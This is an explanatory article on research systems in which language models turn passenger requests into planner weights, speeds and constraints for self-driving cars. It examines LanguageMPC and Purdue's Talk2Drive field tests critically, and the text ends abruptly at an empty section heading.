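# Language models that set a self-driving car's planner weights and limits from passenger instructions

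## What do a planner's weights decide, and where does the passenger's sentence enter?

A self-driving car's planner is the software that turns a picture of the surrounding traffic into a path and a speed. It uses numbers that an engineer normally sets before anyone rides in the car, such as the target speed, the gap to leave to the vehicle in front, and how much a smooth ride matters relative to a quick one. Since 2023, several research groups have let passengers change these numbers by talking. A language model (a model that reads and writes text) receives a remark such as "I'm running late" and a short description of the road, then returns new values for the planner, which still does the driving. What a passenger can get this way, and what can go wrong, depends on how the planner uses these numbers.

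*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) splits the planner's job into layers. Route planning finds the way from start to destination. Behaviour planning chooses between manoeuvres such as following, changing lane or yielding. Trajectory planning computes the exact positions and speeds for the next few seconds. Most of the numbers that a passenger's sentence can change are in the trajectory planning layer.

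### How the planner picks its next move

A common method for this last layer is model predictive control (MPC). *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes an example, a prototype from Daimler Truck's subsidiary Torc Robotics that ran in simulation on recorded traffic scenes.

The program starts from the car's current position, heading and speed. It uses a simple mathematical model of the vehicle to compute where a given sequence of accelerations and steering angles would take the car over the next three seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. It also predicts where nearby road users will be, assuming they keep their present velocity. Each candidate sequence gets a cost, a single number that adds up everything undesirable about the resulting drive, and a solver searches for the sequence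 with the lowest cost. The car carries out only the first tenth of a second of it, then the program repeats the calculation from the car's new position and speed.

The planner discards 2.9 seconds of each three-second plan because traffic forecasts quickly become outdated. If the driver ahead brakes or the road turns out to be slippery, recalculating ten times a second lets the planner correct for this. The discarded part is still useful because it keeps the car from accelerating towards a queue that it would reach in two seconds.

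*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a system built at TU Delft that searches with a variant called model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. MPPI generates many random variations on the current plan, simulates each one, computes its cost, and averages them all, giving each a share that falls exponentially with its cost. For example, if there were only two variations, with costs of 2 and 3, and the parameter that controls the fall-off (the "temperature") were 1, the lower-cost variation would contribute 73% of the average and the other 27%. As before, the car carries out the first action and the program repeats the process.

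### The cost, and a small example

Planners differ in the details of their cost, but a typical one has this shape, added up over all the steps of the plan:

total cost = w₁ × (distance from the intended path)² + w₂ × (difference from the reference speed)² + w₃ × (harshness of acceleration and steering)² + w₄ × (risk of collision)

The cost weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each aim counts against the others. The Delft planner follows this pattern closely, except that it splits smoothness into separate terms for steering angle, steering rate and acceleration. Weights can also change during a drive without a language model. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* (2024), a learning algorithm adapts them for a full-size passenger car.

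Comparing raw weights can mislead, because the terms they apply to can measure different quantities in different units. Before any passenger speaks, the Delft planner has a weight of 300 on deviation from the path and 0.1 on steering rate, but this doesn't mean it treats path deviation as 3,000 times as important.

A toy planner with one decision to make shows what weights do. Suppose the car drives at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the reference speed is 15, and the planner must choose the next speed v. One term penalises being away from the reference speed, the other penalises changing speed, which stands in for comfort:

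cost = w_v(v − 15)² + w_c(v − 10)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest speed, and it is simply a weighted average of the two targets:

v = (15w_v + 10w_c) / (w_v + w_c)

With equal weights, the planner chooses 12.5 m/s. With weights of 7 and 3 in favour of speed, it chooses 13.5. Weights of 70 and 30 also give 13.5, because multiplying both weights by ten multiplies every option's penalty by ten, so the same speed still has the lowest penalty. If a rule also limits v to at most 13, the 7:3 planner chooses 13, and so does every planner with a stronger preference for speed.

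A real planner would run the toy example for several more steps. Without the cap, the equal-weights car goes from 10 to 12.5, then to 13.75, then to about 14.4. The 7:3 car goes to 13.5, then 14.55, then 14.9. Both end up at 15, the reference speed, and the weights only change how quickly they get there. With the cap at 13, both cars stop accelerating at 13 whatever their weights are. The ratios between weights therefore set the driving style within the limits set by the constraints.

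### Soft costs and hard constraints

The cap in the example is a hard constraint, a condition that every permitted plan must meet. The two squared terms are soft costs, which the planner may increase if doing so reduces other costs enough. The distinction matters for safety rules because changing the weights can weaken a rule written as a soft cost, but not one written as a hard constraint.

In Hu and colleagues' general formulation, the planner minimises its cost, but the plan must obey the vehicle's physics, keep speed and steering within bounds, and stay inside the collision-free space. No choice of weights can therefore produce a plan that passes through another car. Working planners are often less strict. In the Torc prototype, the only hard limits apart from the physics are bounds on acceleration, steering and speed. Keeping a safe distance from other vehicles and staying within the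 road edge are soft costs. These two carry the largest penalties, followed by the legal speed limit and traffic lights, then comfort, and the penalties span eight orders of magnitude.

According to *Flexible development and evaluation of machine-learning-supported optimal control and estimation methods* (2022), engineers soften constraints to avoid overly cautious solutions and "infeasibility", the case where no plan meets all the conditions. Collision avoidance can become infeasible when another driver cuts in closer than the safe distance. If no sequence of actions can restore that distance by the next step, a solver that treats the rule as absolute returns no plan, so a soft rule is used to let it return the least bad option. Hajieghrary and colleagues report that their planner relaxed its collision-distance term on 2.5% of steps and its road-edge term on 4.9%. Those figures count intrusions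 into the planner's own margins, not crashes, but a hard constraint would have allowed no intrusions.

The toy planner can exceed a soft limit. If the cap is replaced with a third term that penalises any speed above 13, with a weight of 10, the 7:3 planner chooses 13.25. With a penalty weight of 1,000, it chooses 13.005, which is close enough to a hard limit for most purposes. But if the penalty weight stays at 10 and the first two weights are multiplied by ten, to 70 and 30, the planner chooses 13.45. The car drives faster, even though the ratio between speed and comfort has not changed, because the fixed penalty is now smaller relative to the other weights.

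Multiplying all the weights by the same factor is therefore harmless only if every penalty is multiplied too. In MPPI, even that can change the controller's behavior. If the two sequences from earlier cost 20 and 30 instead of 2 and 3, their ranking is the same, but the average consists almost entirely of the lower-cost one. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues deal with both problems by rescaling. Their language model proposes whole numbers on a scale up to 10, and the software divides each by the mean of them all, then multiplies it by a nominal value that an engineer chose. Doubling all the model's numbers would therefore change nothing. A separate, very high penalty applies when the estimated probability of collision passes 5%. The language model cannot adjust this penalty, which is still a cost rather than a hard constraint.

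### Settings that are not weights

A passenger's sentence can also change numbers other than the weights, most directly the reference speed. In the toy planner, raising it from 15 to 20 while keeping the weights equal moves the first answer from 12.5 to 15. The reference speed is a target, so the car may fall short of it in traffic or briefly exceed it.

The Torc planner has two speed limits. A hard bound caps the speed in any plan, while the road's legal limit is a soft cost in the second tier, which the planner may briefly exceed to avoid something worse.

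Headway is the time gap to the vehicle in front. Engineers state it in seconds because the distance should grow with speed. A headway of 1.5 seconds is 15 metres at 10 m/s and 22.5 metres at 15 m/s. The Torc planner puts headway in its lowest tier, below comfort, so a passenger who asked for a longer gap would be changing one of its weakest preferences.

Some cars follow their path with a controller other than MPC, and the settings differ accordingly. A popular alternative is pure pursuit. *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), a survey of the field, explains that this controller picks a point on the path a set distance ahead, called the look-ahead distance, and turns the front wheels so that a circular arc leads to that point. If the distance is too short, the car weaves around the path, and if it is too long, the car cuts corners, as *Adaptive Lookahead Pure-Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2021) notes.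 *Control Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) shows that the steering correction for a given sideways error scales with 2/d², where d is the look-ahead distance, so doubling the distance cuts the correction to a quarter. The same text suggests increasing the distance in proportion to speed, which leaves the constant of proportionality as the number to tune.

### One sentence on its way to the planner

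*LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traces the request "Could you drive more conservatively?" from the cabin to the controller in Talk2Drive, a system from Purdue University and Toyota that researchers tested in a real car.

Whisper, an open-source speech recogniser, turns the audio into text. Meanwhile, other software writes a plain description of the scene, partly from online weather, map and traffic services. In the example, the car is travelling at 40 km/h behind a vehicle doing 38 km/h, the speed limit is 60 km/h and the weather is sunny. The language model, GPT-4 running on a remote server, receives the request and the description, along with fixed instructions that describe the type of vehicle and give a few sample requests with suitable responses. It also receives a record of this passenger's earlier requests and opinions of the results.

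The model returns a short explanation and a command, which is a line of code that sets the velocity to 40, the look-ahead distance to 12 and the look-ahead ratio to 2.0. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), who later ran the published code, describe the same path from speech to transcript to executable command in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. Before the command takes effect, the software checks that its format is valid and then that its values are feasible and safe. The second check is a bounds check that also uses some information about the road. It blocks, for instance, a target speed above the road's limit or a move to the left when the car is already in the leftmost lane. If the command passes, Autoware, an open-source driving package, adopts the new values and its pure-pursuit controller uses them to steer.

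In the example, the model's explanation calls for reducing speed, but the command sets 40, which is the speed the car was already doing (assuming both are in km/h). The mismatch matters little because the example is an illustration, not a log from a drive, but the command would pass both checks.

Talk2Drive has no cost weights for the model to change. The Delft system does, and its steps differ from Talk2Drive's mainly at the beginning and end. The prompt explains each weight in everyday terms and lists the current values. The model must reply in a fixed, machine-readable format with its interpretation of the request, the weights, the reference speed, and a description of the change for the passenger. The new weights and speed go into the MPPI planner after the passenger agrees to that description.

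### Why not let the model drive?

Other researchers give the model more of the driving task. Some systems turn camera images and text directly into steering and acceleration, and others have a language model propose waypoints, the positions that the car should pass through. These approaches are attractive because no combination of weights and speeds can express some clear requests, such as "Stop behind the red van."

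Cui and colleagues argue against giving a language model direct low-level control, partly on evidence from a simulated benchmark in which the model writes short driving programs. The best version, GPT-4 with human feedback, completed more tasks than rule-based methods but still had a collision rate of 0.9%. In one failure, the instruction was to start driving when a stationary vehicle stood 6.8 metres ahead. The model's program kept the car stopped only if such a vehicle was closer than 5 metres, and otherwise had it proceed at up to the speed limit.

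GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model might well write a better program. But that program would still be written once, from one snapshot, because a language model that needs seconds to answer cannot reassess the scene every tenth of a second, as a planner can. Hu and colleagues add that engineers find it very hard to verify or debug a learned planner whose inner workings they cannot read, whereas they can read a cost function. Limiting the model to choosing the planner's settings rules out cases like the red van but keeps the planner's fast updates, which seems a good trade for requests about driving style.

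### What "drive gently" leaves open

Somebody still has to turn the passenger's words into numbers, and the words alone do not determine them. Two passengers may both ask for a "gentle ride" and want different things. A carsick passenger probably wants slow changes of speed and steering, which depend on the smoothness weights, and may not mind going fast on a straight motorway. A nervous passenger may want a lower speed and a longer gap to the car ahead, which depend on the reference speed and headway.

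The aims also conflict. The Delft prompt includes a warning that a higher penalty on acceleration and braking makes the car smoother but less reactive. How much reactivity a passenger can safely give up depends on the traffic, which is one reason *LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early system of this kind, calls a universal set of weights for all driving scenarios impractical. There is also no agreed threshold for comfort. Cui and colleagues wrote that limits for acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) depend on individual perception and on the situation, and they scored their car's comfort by comparing it with human drivers instead.

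Quite different settings can feel the same to a passenger at first. In the toy planner, a reference speed of 15 m/s with equal weights gives 12.5 m/s after the first step. So does a reference speed of 20 m/s with weights of 1 and 3 in favour of comfort. The first car then levels off at 15 m/s, while the second continues to 20 m/s.

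## How does LanguageMPC turn a model's decisions into controller weights?

LanguageMPC avoids the vagueness of everyday words by not letting the language model set most of the numbers. Sha and colleagues, who released the system in October 2023, prepared short lists of options in advance. The model reads a description of the traffic and picks from the lists, and ordinary code converts each pick into an input for an MPC controller.

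Sha and colleagues mainly wanted the model to supply common sense that an MPC controller with one fixed set of weights lacks, such as who has to yield at a junction. Serving passengers was a side benefit, and the model receives their wishes as extra text. Most of the evidence therefore concerns how well the model interprets traffic rather than what passengers want.

### A left turn, one question at a time

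In the 2023 version of the paper, Sha and colleagues reproduce a complete exchange with the model. The car is turning left through an intersection at 8 m/s, with no traffic light in front of it. An oncoming vehicle is 19.7 metres ahead, moving at 4 m/s. The model works from text instead of camera images. The text lists the roads and lanes around the car and gives every position as an angle and a distance.

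The model judges the other vehicles one at a time. For one vehicle, it receives the position at each tenth of a second over the past second and the lane the vehicle came from. That lane is for straight-ahead traffic only, so the model concludes that the vehicle will go straight. It then records a few words about the vehicle's intention and a 1, which means that the vehicle affects the self-driving car's movement (a 0 would mean it doesn't).

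The model then chooses from three situations: cross normally, wait, or cross fast. It correctly picks "wait", but the list comes with a reminder that left-turning vehicles must yield to oncoming traffic. The common sense it shows is therefore partly the ability to apply a rule the researchers had just supplied.

Finally, the model picks one of 15 actions, which combine five steering ranges with three speed options (faster, maintain, slower). Sha and colleagues instruct it to prefer actions that follow the planned path and to slow down only when anything else would be unsafe, which builds a fairly brisk driving style into the prompt before any passenger asks for one.

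The model contradicts itself at this step. In its reasoning, it chooses "slightly right, slower" but describes that action as steering slightly to the left, and it then records "slightly left, slower". The recorded action suits a left turn, so the mistake did no harm. A check that the answer was on the list would also have accepted "slightly right, slower".

In this exchange, the model replies eight times for a scene with only one other vehicle. The two cars were closing at 11.9 m/s and would have covered the gap between them in under two seconds, so the model's response time would matter a great deal on a real road.

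### Where each choice enters the cost

The controller minimises a total with three parts:

total cost = C_trk + C_act + C_saf

The tracking cost, C_trk, grows as the car departs from its reference path and speed. C_act is the cost of steering and accelerating. The safety cost, C_saf, grows as the car gets too close to other road users.

| What the model picks | What the controller receives | Term affected |
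|---|---|---|
| A reference path | The line to follow | C_trk |
| Yes or no for each nearby vehicle | A mask that keeps or removes that vehicle's data | C_saf |
| An action, defined as a range | The midpoint of the range, called the action bias | C_act |
| A set of weights from a predefined pool | The weights | All three |

Handing the choice of path to a language model is a bigger step than it may look. Sha and colleagues cite, as a basis for their MPC, a design that Guan, Ren and colleagues described in *Integrated Decision and Control* (2021). That design generates several candidate paths from the road layout, works out how well the car could follow each one given the surrounding traffic, and takes the path with the lowest cost. In LanguageMPC, the model's judgement replaces that comparison. (In the left-turn exchange the path was fixed in advance, as a series of waypoints.)

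In that exchange too, the model only names a situation and does not write the weights itself. Each situation corresponds to a set of weights that the researchers chose. This makes the range of possible behaviour narrow but predictable. The model cannot give safety a weight of zero unless one of those sets does, and engineers can test every set before a car uses it.

The action bias sets which action has the lowest action cost. Without a bias, that action is to do nothing. "Slightly left" covers steering angles from 3 to 10 degrees, so its bias is the midpoint, 6.5 degrees. The action cost is then lowest when the car steers 6.5 degrees to the left, and the controller chooses a different angle only if doing so reduces the tracking and safety costs by more than it raises the action cost.

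The toy planner from earlier shows how this differs from changing a weight. With equal weights it chose 12.5 m/s, halfway between its reference speed of 15 and its present speed of 10. Suppose that a "slower" bias makes the comfort term pull towards 6 m/s instead of 10:

cost = (v − 15)² + (v − 6)²

The planner now chooses 10.5 m/s. Weights of 1 and 9 in favour of comfort would have given the same speed without a bias. But if the bias pulls towards 4 m/s, the planner chooses 9.5 and the car slows down. No positive weights could produce that speed in the toy planner, because every weighted average of 15 and 10 lies between them. A bias can therefore produce some speeds that weights can and some that they can't, which matters when interpreting the experiments.

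### A vehicle that the model rules out

The mask is useful because an ordinary MPC controller takes every nearby vehicle into account and can be too cautious. In one of Sha and colleagues' examples, the car goes straight across an intersection without traffic lights while a vehicle with lower priority approaches. The ordinary controller brakes and swerves for the approaching vehicle, which should have given way. With the mask, the controller considers only the slow vehicle directly ahead and follows it through the intersection. A controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) overtakes the slow vehicle on the right in the middle of the intersection, against the traffic rules.

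Some drivers don't yield when they should, though. Once the model has marked a vehicle as irrelevant, the controller has no data about it. If that vehicle fails to yield, C_saf stays at zero for it, and the controller won't brake in response until the model reviews the scene again. A human driver with priority usually keeps checking the side road in case another driver fails to yield.

The weights can also reduce protection, though less drastically, because C_saf is a soft cost. In an invented example, a car can either wait or go. Waiting has a tracking cost of 6 and a safety cost of 0. Going has a tracking cost of 1 and a safety cost of 8 because a vehicle is approaching. At equal weights the totals are 6 and 9, so the car waits. If the model picks weights that halve the safety term, the totals become 6 and 5, and the car goes. If the model masks the approaching vehicle, the total for going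 falls to 1, and raising the safety weight makes no difference because the safety cost is now zero.

In Guan and colleagues' formulation, a change of weights could not have this effect. Their cost contains only the tracking error and the control effort. The safe distances to other vehicles and to the road edge are constraints, as is the stop line at a red light, so if going would break the safe distance, the car has to wait however much time it loses. (In practice Guan and colleagues approximate this with neural networks, which they train with a growing penalty for violations, because solving the exact problem on board took too long.)

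A hard constraint would not solve the masking problem, however. The safe-distance rule in that formulation applies to each vehicle in a set of vehicles of interest, so if the language model removes a vehicle from the set, the rule no longer covers it. Protection has to come from either a separate emergency brake that monitors all traffic or a design that gives the model no mask. The Delft system uses the second approach. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues compute the collision probability over all surrounding road users, and their model has no setting that removes one.

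### Safer at intersections, and slower

Sha and colleagues tested LanguageMPC in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with GPT-3.5 as the language model. They ran 25 scenes for each of five scenario types, including unsignalised intersections, roundabouts, ordinary lanes and emergency obstacle avoidance. They compared LanguageMPC with fixed-weight MPC and four reinforcement-learning methods.

LanguageMPC's clearest gains over MPC came at unsignalised intersections. The "overall cost", a score in which lower is better, fell from 235.6 with MPC to 145.7 with LanguageMPC, and collisions fell from 2 to 0. Average travel time rose from 30.7 to 42.2 seconds, so the car did better partly by taking more than a third longer to get through.

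Whether that is a good deal depends on what the score counts. The 2023 version gives this formula:

overall cost = 30 × inefficiency + travel time + 50 × braking penalty + 5 × distance penalty

Inefficiency measures how far other traffic falls below its maximum speed, counting only the first vehicle in each queue. The braking penalty applies when other vehicles decelerate by more than 1 m/s², and the distance penalty applies when a vehicle braking this hard is within 50 metres of the car. Three of the four terms therefore describe how much the car disturbs other traffic. Sha and colleagues list collisions and failures separately from this sum. A failure is a run in which the car doesn't reach its target within 200 seconds.

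This has a side effect at roundabouts. In the 2023 results, LanguageMPC eliminated the one collision and three failures that plain MPC had there, but its overall cost was slightly higher, at 50.8 against 50.6.

The choice of formula also affects how large the gain at intersections looks. The 2023 version and the revision report the same collision counts and travel times for that scenario, but the overall cost falls by 23% in the 2023 version (from 87.2 to 67.0) and by 38% in the revision. The runs appear to be the same, but the scoring appears to have changed.

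Under the 2023 formula, the 11.5 extra seconds add 11.5 points, and the smoother flow of other traffic subtracts about 32. The two systems would tie if each second counted 2.8 times as much. A passenger who is running late might well value time that highly, so their ranking of the two systems could differ from the published one based on the same measurements.

In the emergency scenes, LanguageMPC had 3 collisions in 25 runs, compared with 8 in 25 for plain MPC. The revised paper's text reports no collisions, which contradicts its own results. The reduction would be substantial if it held up, but the samples are small. If the language model made no difference and the 11 collisions fell at random among the 50 runs, a split at least this favourable to LanguageMPC would occur about one time in twelve. Both of the 2 collisions at unsignalised intersections happened with plain MPC, which would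 occur by chance about one time in four. These results are encouraging, but a few hundred more simulator runs would have made them much more informative.

### Did the weights make the difference?

Sha and colleagues used ablation, switching off some parts of the system to find out which ones helped. These are the results at unsignalised intersections, with the overall costs taken from the revised paper and the other columns from the 2023 version.

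| Parts switched on | Overall cost | Collisions | Failures | Travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain MPC) | 235.6 | 2 | 4 | 30.7 |
| Scene encoding, including the mask | 218.5 | 2 | 3 | 28.7 |
| Action bias and weights | 167.8 | 0 | 2 | 44.0 |
| All | 145.7 | 0 | 1 | 42.2 |

The bias and the weights together account for about three quarters of the reduction in overall cost, the whole reduction in collisions, and the longer travel time. The scene encoding prevents no collisions but makes the car slightly faster, as one would expect when the controller stops braking for vehicles that should yield. In the 2023 results, the scene encoding on its own changed almost nothing at roundabouts.

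The table cannot show how much the weights contributed, because Sha and colleagues never tested them without the action bias. The car at the intersection may have avoided collisions because the model picked more cautious weights, or equally because it kept choosing "slower", which pulls the controller directly towards braking. The toy planner suggests taking the second explanation seriously, since a bias slowed the car in a case where no choice of weights could. Two more rows, one for the weights alone and one for the bias alone, would have settled this with little extra work.

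The comparison with fixed weights also leaves open whether choosing the weights requires a language model. A few lines of code could look up the type of junction on a map and load a cautious set of weights from the same pool. This program would miss subtleties like another driver's apparent intention, but it would respond instantly and consistently. None of the methods compared with LanguageMPC worked this way. They either kept one set of weights everywhere or had learned to drive by trial and error. The experiments therefore show that adapting to the situation works better than not adapting, but they provide less evidence about whether a language model or something simpler should choose the weights.

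### What passengers could ask for

Sha and colleagues demonstrate written instructions in two scenarios. In the first, the car is behind a slow vehicle and could overtake with little risk. The model decides to overtake when instructed to drive aggressively, but slows down and follows when instructed to drive conservatively. In the second, the model receives a warning of road works ahead, which could come from a user or a detailed map, and moves the car out of the affected lanes.

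Both demonstrations are single illustrated examples. LanguageMPC does not report how often the model followed instructions, measurements of acceleration or comfort, or passengers' judgments of the result for either one. It also does not test other wordings, so it is unclear whether "I'd rather not rush" would have had the same effect as a plain request to drive conservatively.

The overtaking example doesn't isolate the effect of the weights either, because the two styles produce different manoeuvres, and the model can cause a lane change through the reference path and the action bias. This may be fine for a passenger who asks for aggressive driving behind a slow lorry, since they probably want to get past it. But a carsick passenger wants the same manoeuvre done more smoothly, and neither demonstration covers that case.

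LanguageMPC was not a conversational system; *InstructMPC* (2025), a later proposal for feeding human instructions to MPC through a language model, describes it as offering no real-time interaction with people. In their Delft experiments, almost three years after LanguageMPC's first version, Martinez-Baselga and colleagues do report the weights and measured driving for eight different passenger requests, though also only in simulation.

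## What happened when people gave spoken instructions to real cars?

In December 2023, two months after the first version of LanguageMPC, Cui, Yang and colleagues at Purdue University published *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, which reports field tests of a system called Talk2Drive. People told a self-driving Lexus how they wanted it to drive and took the wheel if they didn't like the result. In November 2024 the same group published tests of a smaller model that ran on the car's own computer instead of a remote server. People took over far less often with each system than with the alternative the researchers chose for comparison. How strong this evidence is depends on those alternatives and on what a takeover measures.

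### What GPT-4 sent to the Lexus

GPT-4's code for the example command described earlier first sends an "engage" signal to the vehicle for one second. It then gives Autoware's pure-pursuit controller a target velocity of 40, a look-ahead distance of 12 and a look-ahead ratio of 2.0, which sets how the look-ahead distance grows with speed. At 40 km/h the car covers 12 metres in about 1.1 seconds, so the controller steers towards where the car should be after that time. If the model increased the distance to 15 metres, the steering correction for a given sideways error would fall by 36%.

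For a carsick passenger, the model can therefore lower the speed and soften the steering, but none of the three numbers limits how hard the car brakes or accelerates. The prompt also encourages the model to respond to complaints by adjusting the speed. One of its worked examples treats "You drive too aggressively" as being about speed, although the person might equally have disliked the braking.

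The software called the model only after the speech recogniser detected the word "command". Participants were therefore always addressing the car on purpose, and the tests did not cover whether the model could pick out a request from ordinary conversation.

### Orders, complaints and hints

Cui and colleagues wanted to know how plainly people had to speak. They asked participants to phrase requests as they normally would, then sorted them into three levels using a scale linguists use for requests.

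| Level | Kind of request | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Orders and polite requests | "Drive as fast as you can", "Can you drive faster?" |
| II | Strong hints, usually complaints about the driving | "You are driving too conservatively" |
| III | Mild hints | "I feel a bit motion-sick right now", "I'm really in a hurry now" |

Polite questions are at the same level as blunt orders because politeness changes a request's wording more than its content. A mild hint such as "I feel a bit motion-sick" is harder to interpret because it mentions neither speed nor steering. The model has to recognize it as a request and then work out which settings would help.

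A passenger who complains, "You are driving a little bit slow now," wants the car to speed up, but a program that looks for keywords could easily respond to the word "slow" by slowing down further.

### Nine pairs of takeover rates

The researchers ran the highway and intersection tests at a proving ground in Columbus, Indiana, and the parking tests in a lot next to Purdue's football stadium. According to *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows*, a 2024 Purdue University press release, the proving ground used to be an airport runway, and participants spoke the commands from the driver's seat while a researcher in the back watched the model's output. The participants were therefore also the safety drivers.

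The seven participants had an average age of about 27. The paper describes them as 61.4% male and 28.6% female, which adds up to only 90%. The first figure is probably a typo for 71.4%, which would mean five men and two women. Each drive used either Talk2Drive or a simple keyword system, chosen at random, and the participants did not know which. The keyword system responded to words like "accelerate", "left" and "right" by speeding up or changing lanes.

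The takeover rate is the share of test drives in which the participant took control.

| Setting | Level | Keyword system | Talk2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | I | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| | II | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| | III | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Intersection | I | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| | II | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| | III | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Parking | I | 0.07 | 0 |
| | II | 0.20 | 0 |
| | III | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Talk2Drive did better in all nine rows. On the highway, mild hints to Talk2Drive led to about as many takeovers (0.31) as direct orders to the keyword system (0.33), which is a fair indication of what the language model added. Participants still took over in a fifth to a third of the drives in which they only hinted at what they wanted.

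At the intersection, the keyword system did worse with complaints than with mild hints. If its keyword list included words like "slow", a complaint about slow driving could have made the car slow down further, which would annoy a passenger more than a car that did nothing. The samples may also be too small for the pattern to mean anything.

Cui and colleagues don't give the number of drives behind each rate. The keyword rates for parking are consistent with 1, 3 and 10 takeovers in groups of 15 drives. If the groups were about that size, the zeros in the last column are only weak evidence of a low takeover rate, because even with a true rate of 18%, 15 drives would pass without a takeover about one time in twenty.

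The paper's headline figure is a 75.9% reduction in takeovers, but it doesn't explain how to calculate this from the nine rows. A plain average of the rates falls from 0.47 to 0.16, a reduction of 65.9%. Weighting the rows by the number of drives could give a different result, but the gap between the two percentages is another reason to prefer the individual rates to the headline figure.

### What a takeover counts

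The researchers counted a takeover when a participant found the car's behaviour unsatisfactory, which in some of the parking-lot drives meant disliking the new speed. This is broader than the usual sense of the word in discussions of self-driving cars, where a takeover suggests that something dangerous was about to happen.

When passengers ask for speed, takeovers can become rarer while the driving becomes more dangerous. Suppose a passenger says "I'm late". One car ignores this, and the passenger takes over to go faster. Another speeds up so much that the passenger takes over to brake. Each drive counts as one takeover, although only the second involved any danger. A third car closes to half a second behind the vehicle in front, and the drive counts as a success because the passenger is happy with this and doesn't take over.

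Many of the takeovers with the keyword system may have been of the first kind. A keyword program can't respond to "I'm really in a hurry now", so the participant waits, nothing happens, and they take over. It's useful to know that GPT-4 handles such sentences better, but most people would have expected it. Participants may also have guessed which system they had when the car never reacted to hints, which would have given them less reason to wait before taking over.

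Feakins and colleagues later ran Talk2Drive's code with four different models. They also used keyword rules for comparison, but only to check the models' consistency, not as the correct answers.

The experiments did not compare spoken requests with a button for choosing fixed "sport", "comfort" and "eco" modes, although Autoware's *Driving by Conversation*, an article about the Purdue systems, presents spoken requests as an improvement on such modes. A button would have been a tougher comparison than the keyword system because passengers can work out for themselves which mode they need. A carsick passenger, for example, could choose comfort mode directly. I expect a button would have prevented many of the takeovers that occurred with the keyword system, at least for requests about driving style.

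Language should still have advantages over a button, such as letting passengers ask for slightly more speed or a different lane. To measure these advantages, the researchers would have needed another set of drives in which the same people used a mode selector.

The measure also doesn't work for a car without a steering wheel. A robotaxi passenger can't take over, so they will repeat the request or put up with the ride. A count of repeated requests or a rating after the trip would be a better measure for them.

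### How close the car came to other vehicles

Cui and colleagues assessed safety using time to collision, the time two vehicles would take to hit each other if they kept the same speed and direction. They set the critical value at 1.5 seconds, based on the time a person needs to take over and brake. They compared the results with average data from human drivers performing the same manoeuvres.

Talk2Drive had a much longer average time to collision than the human drivers when following another vehicle (7.05 seconds against 4.02), but a shorter one when overtaking (2.63 against 3.26). The margins were smallest when the car went first at the intersection instead of yielding (0.94 against 1.14). Because these are averages, some drives presumably had even smaller margins.

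The paper says the values for not yielding are above the 1.5-second threshold, and that this is reasonable because not yielding is aggressive in itself. That explanation only makes sense if the values are below the threshold, so the sentence is probably a mistake.

The scoring supports this reading. A drive gets 100 points for time to collision if it stays at or above 1.5 seconds and none if it falls below. The human drivers' overall score is 86 for every other manoeuvre but 56 for not yielding, the drop you would expect if time to collision made up 30% of the total and scored zero. Talk2Drive scored 59.87 for not yielding, beating the human drivers only because its speed varied less and its acceleration was gentler. Its shorter time to collision did not lower its score any further.

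The car left about 18% less time than the human drivers did, in the manoeuvre with the least time to spare. But the 0.94 seconds doesn't mean that it nearly crashed, because the threshold comes from research on rear-end collisions and the human drivers fell below it too.

The car beat the baseline on all five overall scores in the 2023 paper but not on every separate measurement, although Purdue University announced that it had outperformed all baseline values. Besides the shorter times to collision, the car's speed varied more than the human drivers' when overtaking or following. Comfort improved more consistently, with lower average acceleration than the human drivers' in all five manoeuvres.

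The group's review, *LLM4AD* (*Proceedings of the IEEE*, 2026), adds a breakdown by how direct the instruction was. For not yielding, the time to collision was 0.89 seconds after both direct requests and strong hints, and 1.04 seconds after mild hints. One overall score also fell below the human baseline, with overtaking after direct requests scoring 85.05 against 86. The speed variance in those drives was 5.02 m²/s², four times the figure for mild hints.

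A likely reason is that direct requests, such as "Drive as fast as you can", were also stronger than indirect ones, such as "I am going to be late for my work". The three levels therefore differ in both how clearly people spoke and how much they wanted. A fair test of clarity would require phrasing the same wish in different ways.

### Six numbers from a model on board

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, used the same Lexus but changed most of the system that turns spoken instructions into driving. Their model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-VL, takes a camera image of the road along with the passenger's words. It returns six numbers, three for the controller that sets the car's acceleration and three for the one that steers.

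The acceleration comes from a PID controller, a common type that combines three responses to an error. Here the error e is the gap between the desired speed and the actual one:

acceleration = K_p × e + K_i × (sum of e over time) + K_d × (rate of change of e)

If the car is driving at 10 m/s and should be at 15, e is 5. The K_p term then adds 1 m/s² to the commanded acceleration if K_p is 0.2, and 2 m/s² if K_p is 0.4. The K_i term keeps growing while the car is too slow, which helps on a hill. The K_d term turns negative as the gap closes, so it reduces the acceleration before the car overshoots.

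Steering uses MPC. In simplified form, its cost is

cost = W_l × (distance from the path)² + W_h × (heading error)² + W_s × (control effort)²

added up over the next few moments. If the model raises W_s relative to the others, the car steers more gently and drifts further from its line.

A separate planner, not the model, sets the path and the desired speeds, and the model's six numbers only determine how the car follows them. They work like the weights in the toy planner, which changed how quickly the car reached 15 m/s but not its final speed. If a passenger says "I am in an urgent situation", the car may reach a planned 50 km/h sooner, but it won't go on to 60. Talk2Drive does almost the opposite, since its main setting is the target speed.

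### Training and driving scores

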